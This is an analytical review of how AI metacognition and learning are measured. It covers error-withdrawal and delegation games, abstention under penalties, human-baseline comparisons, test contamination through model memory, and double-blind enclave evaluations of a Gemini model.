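Eight of the twenty models averaged at least 15 points over the five tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 39.4, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 31.6, and GPT-5.4 was fifth with 27.9. The five models that kept nearly all their answers were four versions of Gemini and a Qwen reasoning model. DeepSeek R1 instead withdrew 91 to 99 per cent of its answers in each task, although nearly all of them were right.

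Sonnet's first place depends on very little evidence. Its highest difference was 93.0 points, in the executive task, where it got 86 of the 88 items right (97.7 per cent) and two wrong. That difference is consistent with Sonnet withdrawing both wrong answers and six of the right ones. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, the difference would have been 43 points and its average would have fallen to about 29.4, putting it fourth. Opus 4.6 made no errors in the same task, so it had no wrong answers to withdraw.

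Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and withdrawal difference was only +0.16. Cacioli also describes the rankings on these two measures as largely inverted, but an inversion would give a strongly negative correlation. Some models do fit that description. GLM-5, for example, ranked first for accuracy and ninth for withdrawal difference, while Haiku ranked thirteenth and second. Overall, accuracy evidently does little to predict whether a model will withdraw its errors, so both are worth measuring.

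The profiles are also hard to interpret. Cacioli takes keeping everything as a sign of monitoring without control, but a model with no monitoring would keep everything too. Telling the two apart would require a separate measure of monitoring on the same items, such as the graded confidence ratings that Cacioli plans to add to the battery.

In the sixth task, the model decides in advance whether to answer directly for full credit if it is right, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 both answered 98.6 per cent of the items directly, while Haiku asked for a hint on 13.9 per cent. Cacioli concludes that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 monitor their answers afterwards but don't adjust their approach beforehand. However, a hint earns at most half a point, so answering directly is the better choice whenever a model has more than an even chance of being right. Some questions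 are easy, such as one asking for the chemical formula of water. Sonnet scored 0.91 on this task and Haiku 0.80, so Sonnet may have asked for few hints because it needed few.

### Passing a question to a teammate

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tests models without asking them about themselves. He borrowed the approach from research on animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but can skip a trial when they are unsure. Language models are trained on so many human descriptions of doubt that they can produce a convincing one whether or not it reflects anything inside them.

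In his Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming for as many right answers as possible between them. The model first sees a record of how often the teammate got earlier questions right. Suppose each would get 50 of 100 questions right. If the model delegates at random, the team can expect 50 right answers. If the model knows exactly which questions it can answer, it can answer those 50 and delegate the rest. The teammate should get about half of those right, for a total of about 75.

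Ackerman tested models from 2024 and 2025 in a game where they could answer each question or delegate it. The questions covered graduate-level science and obscure facts, in both multiple-choice and short-answer formats. He had already recorded which questions each model got right outside the game. A model that can recognize its own limits should keep those questions and delegate the others.

But a model might also delegate any question that looks hard. To rule that out, he controlled statistically for the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question and its share of symbols and digits. For the science questions, he added human ratings of difficulty. For some models, he also used the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

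After these corrections, many models were still more likely to keep a question if they could answer it, and this tendency was generally stronger in newer models. The effect was small. The highest correlation between earlier success and the choice to answer was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. When Ackerman replaced earlier success with the model's earlier uncertainty, calculated from its token probabilities, the correlation came close to 0.5 for the best model. This second measure is fairer in one respect, because a model can't be expected to delegate a question when it was sure of its wrong answer.

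When deciding whether to delegate a question, the models often relied on how it looked as much as on their own uncertainty, and this sometimes misled them. Several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those. Most teams scored substantially lower than their better member would have alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's teams ever scored higher, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

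Ackerman concedes that his controls may not remove every visible sign of difficulty and that developers may have trained some models to know which kinds of question they do badly on. A stricter test could also control for other models' results on the same questions, as the cross-prediction tests do.

### Choosing a different answer

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate what it would say. Ackerman gave a model a question it had answered before, told it that its answer was wrong without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out what it would normally choose and then choose something else.

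Models change some answers merely because the wording around a question has changed. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, in which he told the model that its response had been lost and asked it to choose again. He then calculated how much more often it changed its answer in the game:

Normalised lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20 per cent of its answers in the neutral version and 50 per cent in the game, its lift is (50 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 37.5 per cent. Many models had a positive lift, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

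A model could also change more answers without anticipating anything, and Ackerman tested for three such shortcuts. The first is to pick an option at random. A model doing this should be right no more often than chance on questions it had first got wrong, but all the models with a lift did better than chance. The second is to pick something implausible. Most of the models, however, tended to switch to the option they had previously rated second, as someone would after ruling out a first choice. The third is to become more erratic, which would spread the probability more evenly over the options, and several models showed this pattern.

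Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of the shortcuts could explain. This is reasonable evidence that they could anticipate their own answers. However, the models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, whereas a model that anticipates its answer should find it easiest to avoid the ones it was sure of. Ackerman suggests that if the models do simulate their own answers, they do it differently from people.

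### Self-knowledge or a habit of caution?

Testing systems by their choices avoids relying on their unreliable self-descriptions, but those choices may reflect a general tendency to answer or decline rather than knowledge of their limits. A developer can train a model to say "I don't know" more often, or to be more assertive, without improving that knowledge. In the Delegate Game, OpenAI's models nearly always showed a bias towards answering. GPT-5's bias was the most extreme, which Ackerman thinks may explain its weak result. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate who had answered every earlier question correctly. Cacioli also acknowledges that keeping or withdrawing an answer may reflect a model's response style. His probes have no stated payoff, so a model that is usually right has no particular reason to withdraw an answer.

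Varying the stakes helps to separate habit from judgment. Here is an invented example with 100 questions. A system has a 95 per cent chance of being right on 40 of them, 80 per cent on 30, and 40 per cent on the other 30. The table gives the expected score for three ways of behaving:

| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 74 | 48 | −4 | −160 |
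| Always withholds the 30 least certain answers | 62 | 54 | 38 | −10 |
| Adjusts to the stated penalty | 74 | 54 | 38 | 20 |

A test that used only a penalty of 1 or 3 wouldn't distinguish the system with a fixed habit from the one that adjusts. The system with the fixed habit is too cautious when there is no penalty and not cautious enough when the penalty is 9.

Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini, by default, declined 63 per cent of the SimpleQA questions and got 43 per cent of its answers right. When told that there was no penalty for errors, it answered almost everything. Its right answers rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent of all questions, and its wrong ones from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent, so only about 9 per cent of the extra answers were right. The model's caution depended partly on the prompt, but it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When both models were told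 that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini also answered more questions correctly than o4-mini, 21.8 per cent against 20.2 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent under the same instruction. Opus had declined about a third of the questions by default, and the nine-point rise means it could have answered at least a quarter of those correctly. Comparing the default accuracy of Opus and GPT-5 would therefore exaggerate how much less Opus knows.

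A model that declines more questions when a test states a higher penalty for wrong answers still may not know its own abilities, because it could be declining whatever would look hard to anyone. Stating the penalty also makes the test less realistic, since, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A good assistant should work out for itself that a wrong guess about a lift's weight limit is worse than a wrong guess about an acronym, and a test that states the penalty can't show whether it does.

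### Monitoring one's own learning

Students who are revising have to judge how well they have learned each topic, notice their mistakes and decide what to study next. Liu and colleagues write that weak students often overestimate what they know and prepare too little, while underconfident students may spend their time inefficiently. Training and experience can improve these judgments, even in children as young as three.

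An AI system that learns on the job faces the same decisions, but gain, the measure used in Continual Learning Bench, doesn't show whether the system could tell what it had learned. For example, when agents in that benchmark held on to wrong early conclusions, they may not have doubted them, or they may have had doubts but failed to act on them.

Cacioli's learning task comes closer, because the model has to infer a rule from a few examples and then decide whether to stand by its answer. Seventeen of the twenty models got all six deliberately misleading items wrong, and they kept and bet on every one of those answers. Sonnet, the overall leader, had its lowest withdrawal difference in this task, at 8.3 points. There are only six misleading items, and the model needs each rule for only one question, but the result suggests that models may be poor at noticing when they have learned the wrong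 thing. The battery also has eight items on detecting errors and eight on judging an answer in advance, too few to rank models on either skill.

A fuller test could borrow its design from research on studying. The tester gives a system 60 facts about an unfamiliar database and asks how likely it is to remember each one. The next day, the system chooses 20 of them to study again before a test. An identical copy takes the test without restudying. Suppose the copy has forgotten 24 of the 60 facts. A random choice of 20 would include 8 of those on average, and a perfect choice would include 20. A system that picks 14 of the forgotten facts has achieved (14 − 8) / (20 − 8), or half, of the possible improvement over chance.

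Comparing the ratings with the choices would show whether a failure is in monitoring or control. If the system gives low ratings to the facts it has forgotten but restudies others, the failure is in control. If another model can choose the 20 facts equally well from the text alone, the system may only be judging which facts are generally hard to remember.

The harness complicates such a test, because a system that still has all 60 facts in its context won't have forgotten any. The tester would have to clear the context and leave only the notes the system chose to write. The system would then need to know what its notes cover and which of them are unreliable. To test whether it notices errors, the tester could alter a few notes overnight, then count how many altered notes and how many unaltered notes the system checks against the database before using them.

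## Can AI systems be compared with people on these abilities?

If a system chooses 20 facts to restudy and had forgotten 14 of them, it has done better than chance, but the score alone doesn't show whether that is a good result. Giving people the same task would provide a comparison.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with people on all ten of DeepMind's faculties. A large sample of people would do the same tasks as the AI systems, with the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school diploma. They set this minimum because many real situations require abilities that develop fully only in adulthood and improve with schooling. For each faculty, a system's result would be the percentage of the sample that it outperforms.

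A system that scored below the human median on any of the ten faculties would have a significant weakness. One above the median on all ten would match at least half the people sampled on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the best human score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

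Few people would probably score above the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, about one in eleven would. A system that fell below the median on one ability could therefore still be above it on more abilities than most people are.

### Who is in the sample?

Here is an invented example of how the sample of people affects the result. A system takes a test alongside 100 adults who represent the adult population. It outperforms 18 of the 20 who didn't complete upper secondary education, 24 of the 40 who completed it but have no degree, and 14 of the 40 with degrees.

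| Sample | People outperformed | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 56 of 100 | 56% |
| Adults with at least upper secondary education | 38 of 80 | 47.5% |
| Graduates | 14 of 40 | 35% |

The same score puts the system above the median for all adults but below the median for the sample DeepMind proposes. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that AI researchers often test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or collaborators. They cite a review of human baselines that also found small samples, different questions for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty.

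Researchers can also change the sample after the test by excluding people who did badly. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), people and models had to learn by trial and error whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four made-up words, and the correct answers reversed from time to time. The researchers excluded anyone who was right less than 80 per cent of the time, which removed 17 of the 58 people. If a model was right 85 per cent of the time and outperformed those 17 and 12 of the other 41, it would be ahead of 50 per cent of all participants but only 29 per cent of those who remained. The rule removes people who clicked at random, but it also removes people who tried and failed to learn, who should be counted in a measure of human learning.

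Small samples make percentiles imprecise. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) had 46 people play 100 rounds each of a game about gathering evidence and drawing conclusions. They won between about 37 and 77 per cent of their rounds, and the best models were within that range. With 46 people, a system that seems to be at the median could easily be 14 percentile points higher or lower. Most of the players won between 55 and 67 per cent, and luck alone could move a player's result by about ten percentage points in either direction over 100 rounds. A small change in a model's score could therefore move it past many people whose ranking was partly due to luck.

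*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks developers who compare an AI system with people to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they had. It also asks for any important differences between the human test and the AI test. Readers need these details to interpret a claim of "human level".

### Why a test can work for people but not for models

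Even with a perfect sample, the same questions may measure different things in people and in models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Language models can struggle with larger numbers, so a good score on AIME doesn't show that a model could solve the same problems if the numbers were larger. Models may also have seen the questions in training, and they can be sensitive to small changes in wording that exam writers have no reason to test in people.

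Exams also rely on the fact that some abilities go together in people. Someone who has mastered calculus must be able to store new information, so a mathematics exam reveals something about their memory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. GPT-5 had learned its mathematics during training.

Bean and colleagues examined how well researchers deal with such problems. Their 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024:

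| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Among the definitions, 47.8 per cent were contested, as definitions of metacognition are. The 53.4 per cent is probably too high, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. On a random sample of 46 papers that two reviewers read, their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review covers all kinds of benchmark and ends before the tests of 2025 and 2026, so it can't show how good the newer tests of learning and metacognition are. It does show that weak evidence of validity was common in the field that produced them.

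### A learning task for people and models

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people who had played an alchemy game in an earlier experiment. The player chooses one of six potions, then picks two or four ingredients in order and finds out whether the recipe was right. Some recipes share a hidden structure, so solving one helps with another. After a short practice, the player has 144 turns and can attempt any potion on each turn. In a surprise test afterward, the player must give every recipe four times, along with the recipes for two new potions, which follow from the others.

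The people had to remember what they had tried. Many worked through the ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, so they only had to remember their method and their last attempt. The models didn't have to remember their choices, because the researchers added each one to the prompt for the next turn. A person who works around a limited memory might therefore find a recipe as quickly as a model that rereads a complete record. The game can fairly compare how fast people and models find recipes, but it is a poor test of whether they learn in the same way.

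The people gradually explored the potions and learned to make them, and their approaches varied widely. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or did surprisingly badly. Repeated runs of the same model also varied little, so running one model 50 times doesn't capture the range of behavior that testing 50 people would.

The surprise test matters because a player can do well during the game without learning much. A player who finds one recipe early and repeats it will succeed on nearly every turn, but will know only 4 of the 24 answers about the original six potions, or 17 per cent. This player could be in a top percentile for the game and a bottom one for the test.

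It is less clear that the models could not learn the other recipes. Neither the models nor the people knew about the test, and the people received no extra reward for learning, so the result may reflect a lack of curiosity rather than ability. Burnell and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it tends to do. Telling both groups about the test in advance would help separate the two.

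Molinaro and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Asking models to reason step by step, or to imitate the students who had taken part, helped only a little. The text format doesn't explain the difference, because the conclusions were the same when GPT-5.4, which can operate a computer, played on the same kind of online platform as the people.

Another experiment, in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026), compares people and an AI agent on observational learning, which the benchmarks described earlier neglect. Both watched instructional videos and answered questions on the material. Both improved as they saw more videos, but people needed only a few, often a single good one, and the agent remained less accurate. The result is only suggestive, because the human sample was small and the researchers don't consider it representative.

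### A confidence rating from a person and from a model

Psychologists usually treat people's confidence ratings as reports of how sure they feel. With a model, the tester has to choose between its stated confidence and its token probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these don't measure the same thing. Token probabilities have no equivalent in a person's answer, so stated confidence is the more natural choice.

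*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that further training with human feedback made GPT-4's token probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because the scoring models used in such training favour confident responses. If a model is more overconfident than 80 per cent of people, it may be poor at monitoring its own thinking, or its training may have rewarded it for sounding sure. The rating scale psychologists use can't distinguish between these two explanations.

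Differences in ability also complicate the comparison. Sensitivity scores rise when a task is easy, so a model that does well on a task will tend to outscore a person who struggles with it, even if both are equally good at monitoring. Testers could match the difficulty by giving the model and the person different questions, but then the two would no longer be doing the same task. Testers could instead keep the same questions and divide meta-d' by d' to adjust for the difference in performance.

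Percentiles based on that ratio can mislead, because Rahnev found that people's scores on it change a lot from one day to the next. Chance widens the spread of human scores, which pushes a precisely measured system towards the middle. If scores follow a bell curve and are as unreliable as in his data, a system that is truly better than 90 per cent of people would seem to beat about 80 per cent of them if each person completed 400 trials, and 73 per cent if each completed 100. DeepMind's plan would need either a more repeatable measure of metacognition or very long tests for the human sample.

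### The same tools

DeepMind's requirement that people have the same tools as the AI can also defeat the purpose of the comparison. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests an agent on building other AI agents for business tasks. Two people attempted each task, with a suggested limit of four hours, and could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared them with an agent that ran on the same model.

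The agent trailed the better of the two people on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either of them. This suggests that a person can still add something to the model's work, but it doesn't show how well people do on their own. The comparison also averaged three successful attempts by the agent, which leaves out its failures. With two people per task, the agent can outperform neither, one or both of them, so a percentile would mean very little.

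Taking the assistant away would create a different problem, because many people who do such work now have one. Testing people both with and without it would show how they perform in each case, at about twice the cost.

### Two other human yardsticks

Collecting good human data is expensive, so two schemes from 2025 use descriptions of human ability instead. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators have nine five-level scales, with level 5 representing full human ability. Metacognition shares a scale with critical thinking, and learning shares one with knowledge and memory.

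GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached levels 2 to 3 on the metacognition scale. At level 2, an assistant does someone's weekly shopping on a budget, replaces unavailable items sensibly and asks only when in doubt. At level 4, it has to work out whether any attachments are missing from some paperwork and whether to ask for them. On the learning scale, language models were at level 3, which covers systems that draw general patterns from huge datasets but can't learn in real time. A level 4 system learns gradually from its surroundings and concentrates on gaps in its knowledge, which also requires metacognition.

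The metacognition rating is based on narrow evidence from three existing benchmarks, which test whether a model can identify the information it needs, recognise unknowable facts and deal with conflicting evidence. The researchers estimated how much metacognition each question demanded and checked how models performed at each level of demand. They defined these levels without reference to human performance, so a rating of 3 can't be used to work out what share of people would reach that level. The learning rating is based on experts' analysis of how the systems work.

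OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges that many areas still lack formal tests with comparable results for people and AI, so expert judgement fills the gaps. It also notes that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Review by 25 outside experts makes careless ratings less likely, but it can't replace measurements. The experts finalised the ratings in November 2024, and OECD's *From PISA to AI* announced an update for early 2026. Analysts already use the indicators in practice, for example in *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which compares them with the requirements of occupations to estimate which jobs AI could affect most.

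Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten broad abilities, weighted equally, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on human test scores. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Metacognition isn't one of the ten abilities. The closest item is avoiding made-up facts, worth 4 of the 100 points, on which both models scored zero.

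The scheme covers learning mostly under long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. Typical tasks are to recall the ending of a story the user shared yesterday, or to format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Both models scored zero out of 10. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a long context as a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness. A model can reread a whole codebase each time, but they argue that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and won't work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

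This conflicts with DeepMind's framework, under which an assistant should score above zero if it saves the balance-sheet standard in a file and applies it on Friday. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a psychologist wouldn't let someone bring a notebook to a memory test. That is reasonable for a test of memory without aids, but the assistant's user cares only about whether the balance sheet is right. Their stronger point is that notes may work for a week but fail after a year, and experiments can settle whether that is true.

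In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) criticises giving each ability equal weight. A system with no long-term memory can still score up to 90 points on the other abilities, though it is doubtful that one that cannot retain new information is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would have a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the separate scores along with the total.

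| | Burnell and colleagues | OECD | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | A representative sample of adults with upper secondary education | Descriptions of human ability | A description of a well-educated adult |
| Learning | A faculty of its own | One scale with knowledge and memory | Mainly long-term memory storage |
| Metacognition | A faculty of its own | One scale with critical thinking | No separate score |
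| Evidence so far | Invented profiles that illustrate the method | Existing tests and expert judgement | Tasks that people grade by hand |

DeepMind's plan has the best human baseline, but the paper contains no results. The other two schemes have results, but neither compares models with a large sample of people who took the same tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say anyone can grade the tasks and reach their own estimate, so their scheme is easy to use, but two graders may disagree.

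### Should people be the yardstick at all?

One objection to ranking AI systems against people is that the ranking often doesn't show whether a system is good enough for its job. Suppose most people detect only three in ten of their own mistakes at some task. A system that detects four in ten might outperform 90 per cent of people and still be too unreliable for a hospital. Burnell and colleagues agree that a cognitive profile can't replace testing a system on the job it will do, and that researchers have yet to show what a weakness in one faculty means in practice.

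Human abilities may also be a poor guide to what to measure in AI systems. Burnell and colleagues think that some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for AI, and that AI probably has processes people lack. A list of abilities based on human ones could miss, for example, whether a system can combine what thousands of its copies learned separately.

Romero and colleagues want to compare AI with people, though they accept that every human sample is biased and that attempts at culture-free tests have failed. They argue that without this comparison, it is hard to tell which human tasks AI could take over or to explain AI's risks to the public. The OECD adds that human abilities are fairly stable, while AI benchmarks quickly become too easy. Ranking models only against each other would avoid the problems with human samples, but a model's rank would change with every new release.

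Measuring people and models on the same scale makes most sense if they find the same things difficult. Romero and colleagues cite experiments with simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, in which models succeeded less often as difficulty rose on measures that people can understand. In *AppSci-Bench*, people's scores and the agent's correlated at 0.81 across tasks, but this is weak support because the people could use the same model as the agent. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026), a review, describes strong similarities in how people and language models respond to statistical patterns while learning. Most of that research used simple associations, and the alchemy game shows that the similarity can break down when learners choose their own goals.

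Romero and colleagues propose to improve the yardstick by tying each level of difficulty to the share of the world's population that could succeed:

Level = −log(share who succeed) / log(B)

Success becomes rarer by a factor of B at each level. If B is 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, and one in a hundred can answer a level 2 question. A model's level would then mean the same thing on different tests.

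No one has tested a representative sample of the world, so the researchers use a language model to estimate the missing results. The model receives a question, the success rate of a known group, and descriptions of that group and the world population, then predicts how everyone else would do. The researchers checked the method by predicting a full test sample's results from a subgroup's, and report low errors for the best version. But everyone in those samples had taken the test, while the estimate for the world must also cover many people who would never take it. The method is promising for adjusting for a known difference in age or schooling, but one AI model's estimate is weak evidence for ranking another against humanity.

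For many practical decisions, a much smaller group would be enough. A company that wants to know whether an assistant learns its database as quickly as a new analyst should give the same forty questions to a few dozen new analysts, with the tools they would have at work. Most adults don't know SQL, so scores from a representative sample would mostly reflect that rather than how quickly an analyst learns the database.

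## What would a mature test require, and who is building one?

A company that gives the same forty questions to its assistant and to a few dozen new analysts finds out how well each learns the company's database. A general claim that a system can learn, or can monitor itself, needs a stricter test. Burnell and colleagues set five conditions for the tasks in their framework. Each task should target one ability, testers should keep the items private, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks for each ability should also vary in difficulty for people, and in structure and format. All five conditions are harder to meet in a test of learning or metacognition than in a set of separate questions.

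### Testing one ability at a time

To answer a question about an unfamiliar database, a system has to understand the question, write SQL, interpret the output and remember what it found before. A weakness in any of these could cause a low score. Testers can't remove the other abilities from the task, so they have to measure the effects of those abilities with extra runs.

A learning test needs four sets of runs, where an ordinary benchmark needs one. Comparing the runs with and without experience gives the gain. The other two sets are runs with an irrelevant history and runs in which the tester reveals the hidden structure. A metacognition test needs fewer extra runs, but it needs other models for the cross-prediction test.

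### Private items and systems that take notes

Test questions often end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one analysis that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models, and another in which leaks inflated scores more for larger models. Keeping the questions private helps, but an evaluator who tests a commercial model in the usual way sends every question to the company's servers in readable form. The evaluator then has to trust the company not to store the questions or train on them.

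Memory makes this problem worse. A system that learns is supposed to keep notes on what it encounters. After forty database questions, it may have noted that electronics prices are in cents and that the old price column is out of date, which is close to having an answer key. An outsider can't confirm that anyone has deleted notes stored on the company's servers, and any notes that remain at the next test session also make the baseline unreliable.

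A leak also does more damage in a learning test than in an ordinary benchmark, where one leaked question spoils only that item. All the questions in a learning test depend on the same hidden structure, so one leaked note about the database can spoil the whole sequence. Leaks cause a different problem in a metacognition test, because a model that has memorised the answers makes few errors, and the tester needs errors to find out whether the model can detect them.

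The problem is easier to solve with open systems, which testers can run on their own machines and then wipe. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) announced the winners of a $37,500 prize for open-source systems that play its games, some of which are hidden. Tufa Labs won first place with "The Duck", a small open model that plays by writing and running code. But most people use commercial systems, whose makers don't share the weights.

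### Hiding the test and the model from each other

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a way to test a commercial model without the evaluator seeing the model's weights or the company, in this case Google, seeing the evaluator's prompts.

The method relies on a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure, which works roughly like this:

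1. One party starts an enclave on a rented computer. The chip creates a temporary encryption key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.
2. The enclave calculates a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Both parties check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expect.
3. The company sends in the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in the prompts and any scoring code.
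4. Each party reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out. A program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
5. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever of them they have agreed on.

In the pilot, AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts about dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from the reserve set of a safety benchmark by MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes the software for exchanging and approving the code. Its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an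 earlier trial in 2024, in which Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

*Double Blind Evals* gives no scores. The pilot is evidence that two organisations can carry out the procedure with real secrets, but it can't show how much secrecy affects a result. To measure that, the evaluators would have to compare a model's scores on secret prompts with its scores on equally difficult public ones.

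The protection was also incomplete. Parts of Gemini depend on Google's own unpublished code, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work, so the evaluators couldn't inspect everything or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published source exactly. Google's services sign and verify the report on what the enclave is running, so the evaluators have to trust Google for part of the check.

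Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave's guarantee holds as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. The evaluators in the pilot had less protection than this suggests, because Google both provided the cloud and owned the model. The arrangement probably guards well against accidental leaks, but less well against a company determined to cheat. Because the weights stay hidden, evaluators also can't inspect them to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one customers use.

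An enclave could solve the problem of leftover notes. When it stops, it destroys its keys, so anything the system wrote down becomes unreadable, and the next run can start in a new enclave. But the pilot used a fixed set of prompts and didn't need memory. A learning test would also need the database, the feedback and the harness inside the enclave. If a product keeps its memory on other servers, the tester would have to leave that part out or rebuild it, and would then be testing something other than the product. Testing what a system retains after a week would require an enclave that runs all week, or a safe way to store the encrypted memory between sessions.

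Larger models would also need many connected enclaves, which Trask and colleagues leave for later work. They put the slowdown from encryption at less than 5 per cent and consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacles.

### Who checks the results?

An auditor of an ordinary benchmark can check the questions, the answer key and the marking. For a learning test, the auditor also needs copies of the system's memory before and after each run, and proof that the runs without experience started with no leftover memory. The auditor should then repeat some of the runs. A metacognition test is easier to audit if the testers hand over every confidence rating, not just a summary, because the auditor can check whether another scoring formula would reverse the ranking.

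The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, led policy research at OpenAI for seven years. The institute had raised $7.5 million at its launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage and more than thirty other researchers propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 is roughly the current state, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 would be reliable enough to support an international treaty. An audit that inspected a system's memory would need more access than level 1 usually provides.

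AVERI's staff assessed the model's responses in the double-blind pilot, so Google didn't grade its own model. But AVERI also helped write *Double Blind Evals*, so someone else should check the procedure. Burnell and colleagues report that they are working with academic researchers on private tests of cognitive abilities. Because DeepMind also makes Gemini, a test on which Gemini did well would convince few people without an outside audit.

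### A competition for new tests

DeepMind has also offered prizes to other people for designing tests. Its hackathon with Kaggle ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026 and had five tracks, including learning and metacognition. Entrants could run their tests on a range of leading models through Kaggle's platform. According to the announcement by Burnell and colleagues, the prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries in each track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Results were due on 1 June.

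In a month, entrants can write tasks and run them on a few models, but they hardly have time to recruit a representative sample of people, repeat the runs and arrange an audit. Even the best entry would therefore be a promising design that still needed most of the work described here.

One entry in the executive functions track shows why tasks should vary in difficulty. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, the entrant's own account, describes a test in which models plan employees' shifts. A conventional program calculates the best possible schedule, and the model's schedule gets a score from 0 to 100 in comparison. The smallest problems have 105 slots to fill and the largest 3,360. These are the four models with the highest averages:

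| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

The small problems barely separate the first three models. Opus ranks last of the four on small and medium problems but second on large ones, so a test with only one size could have given a misleading ranking. The sizes measure how hard a problem is for a planner, but not yet how hard it is for people, which is what Burnell and colleagues want to vary. They point out that some tasks are easy for people and hard for AI.

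The design has two features that a learning test could borrow. A program generates the problems, so testers can replace any that leak. Testers also know the best achievable score, which was often unknown for Continual Learning Bench. A program that generates databases with known hidden rules could also calculate how well an ideal learner would do after each question.

Mixing easy and hard questions in a test of metacognition inflates sensitivity scores. The tester can avoid this by grouping questions of similar difficulty and scoring each group separately, but each group then needs enough questions to give a reliable score.

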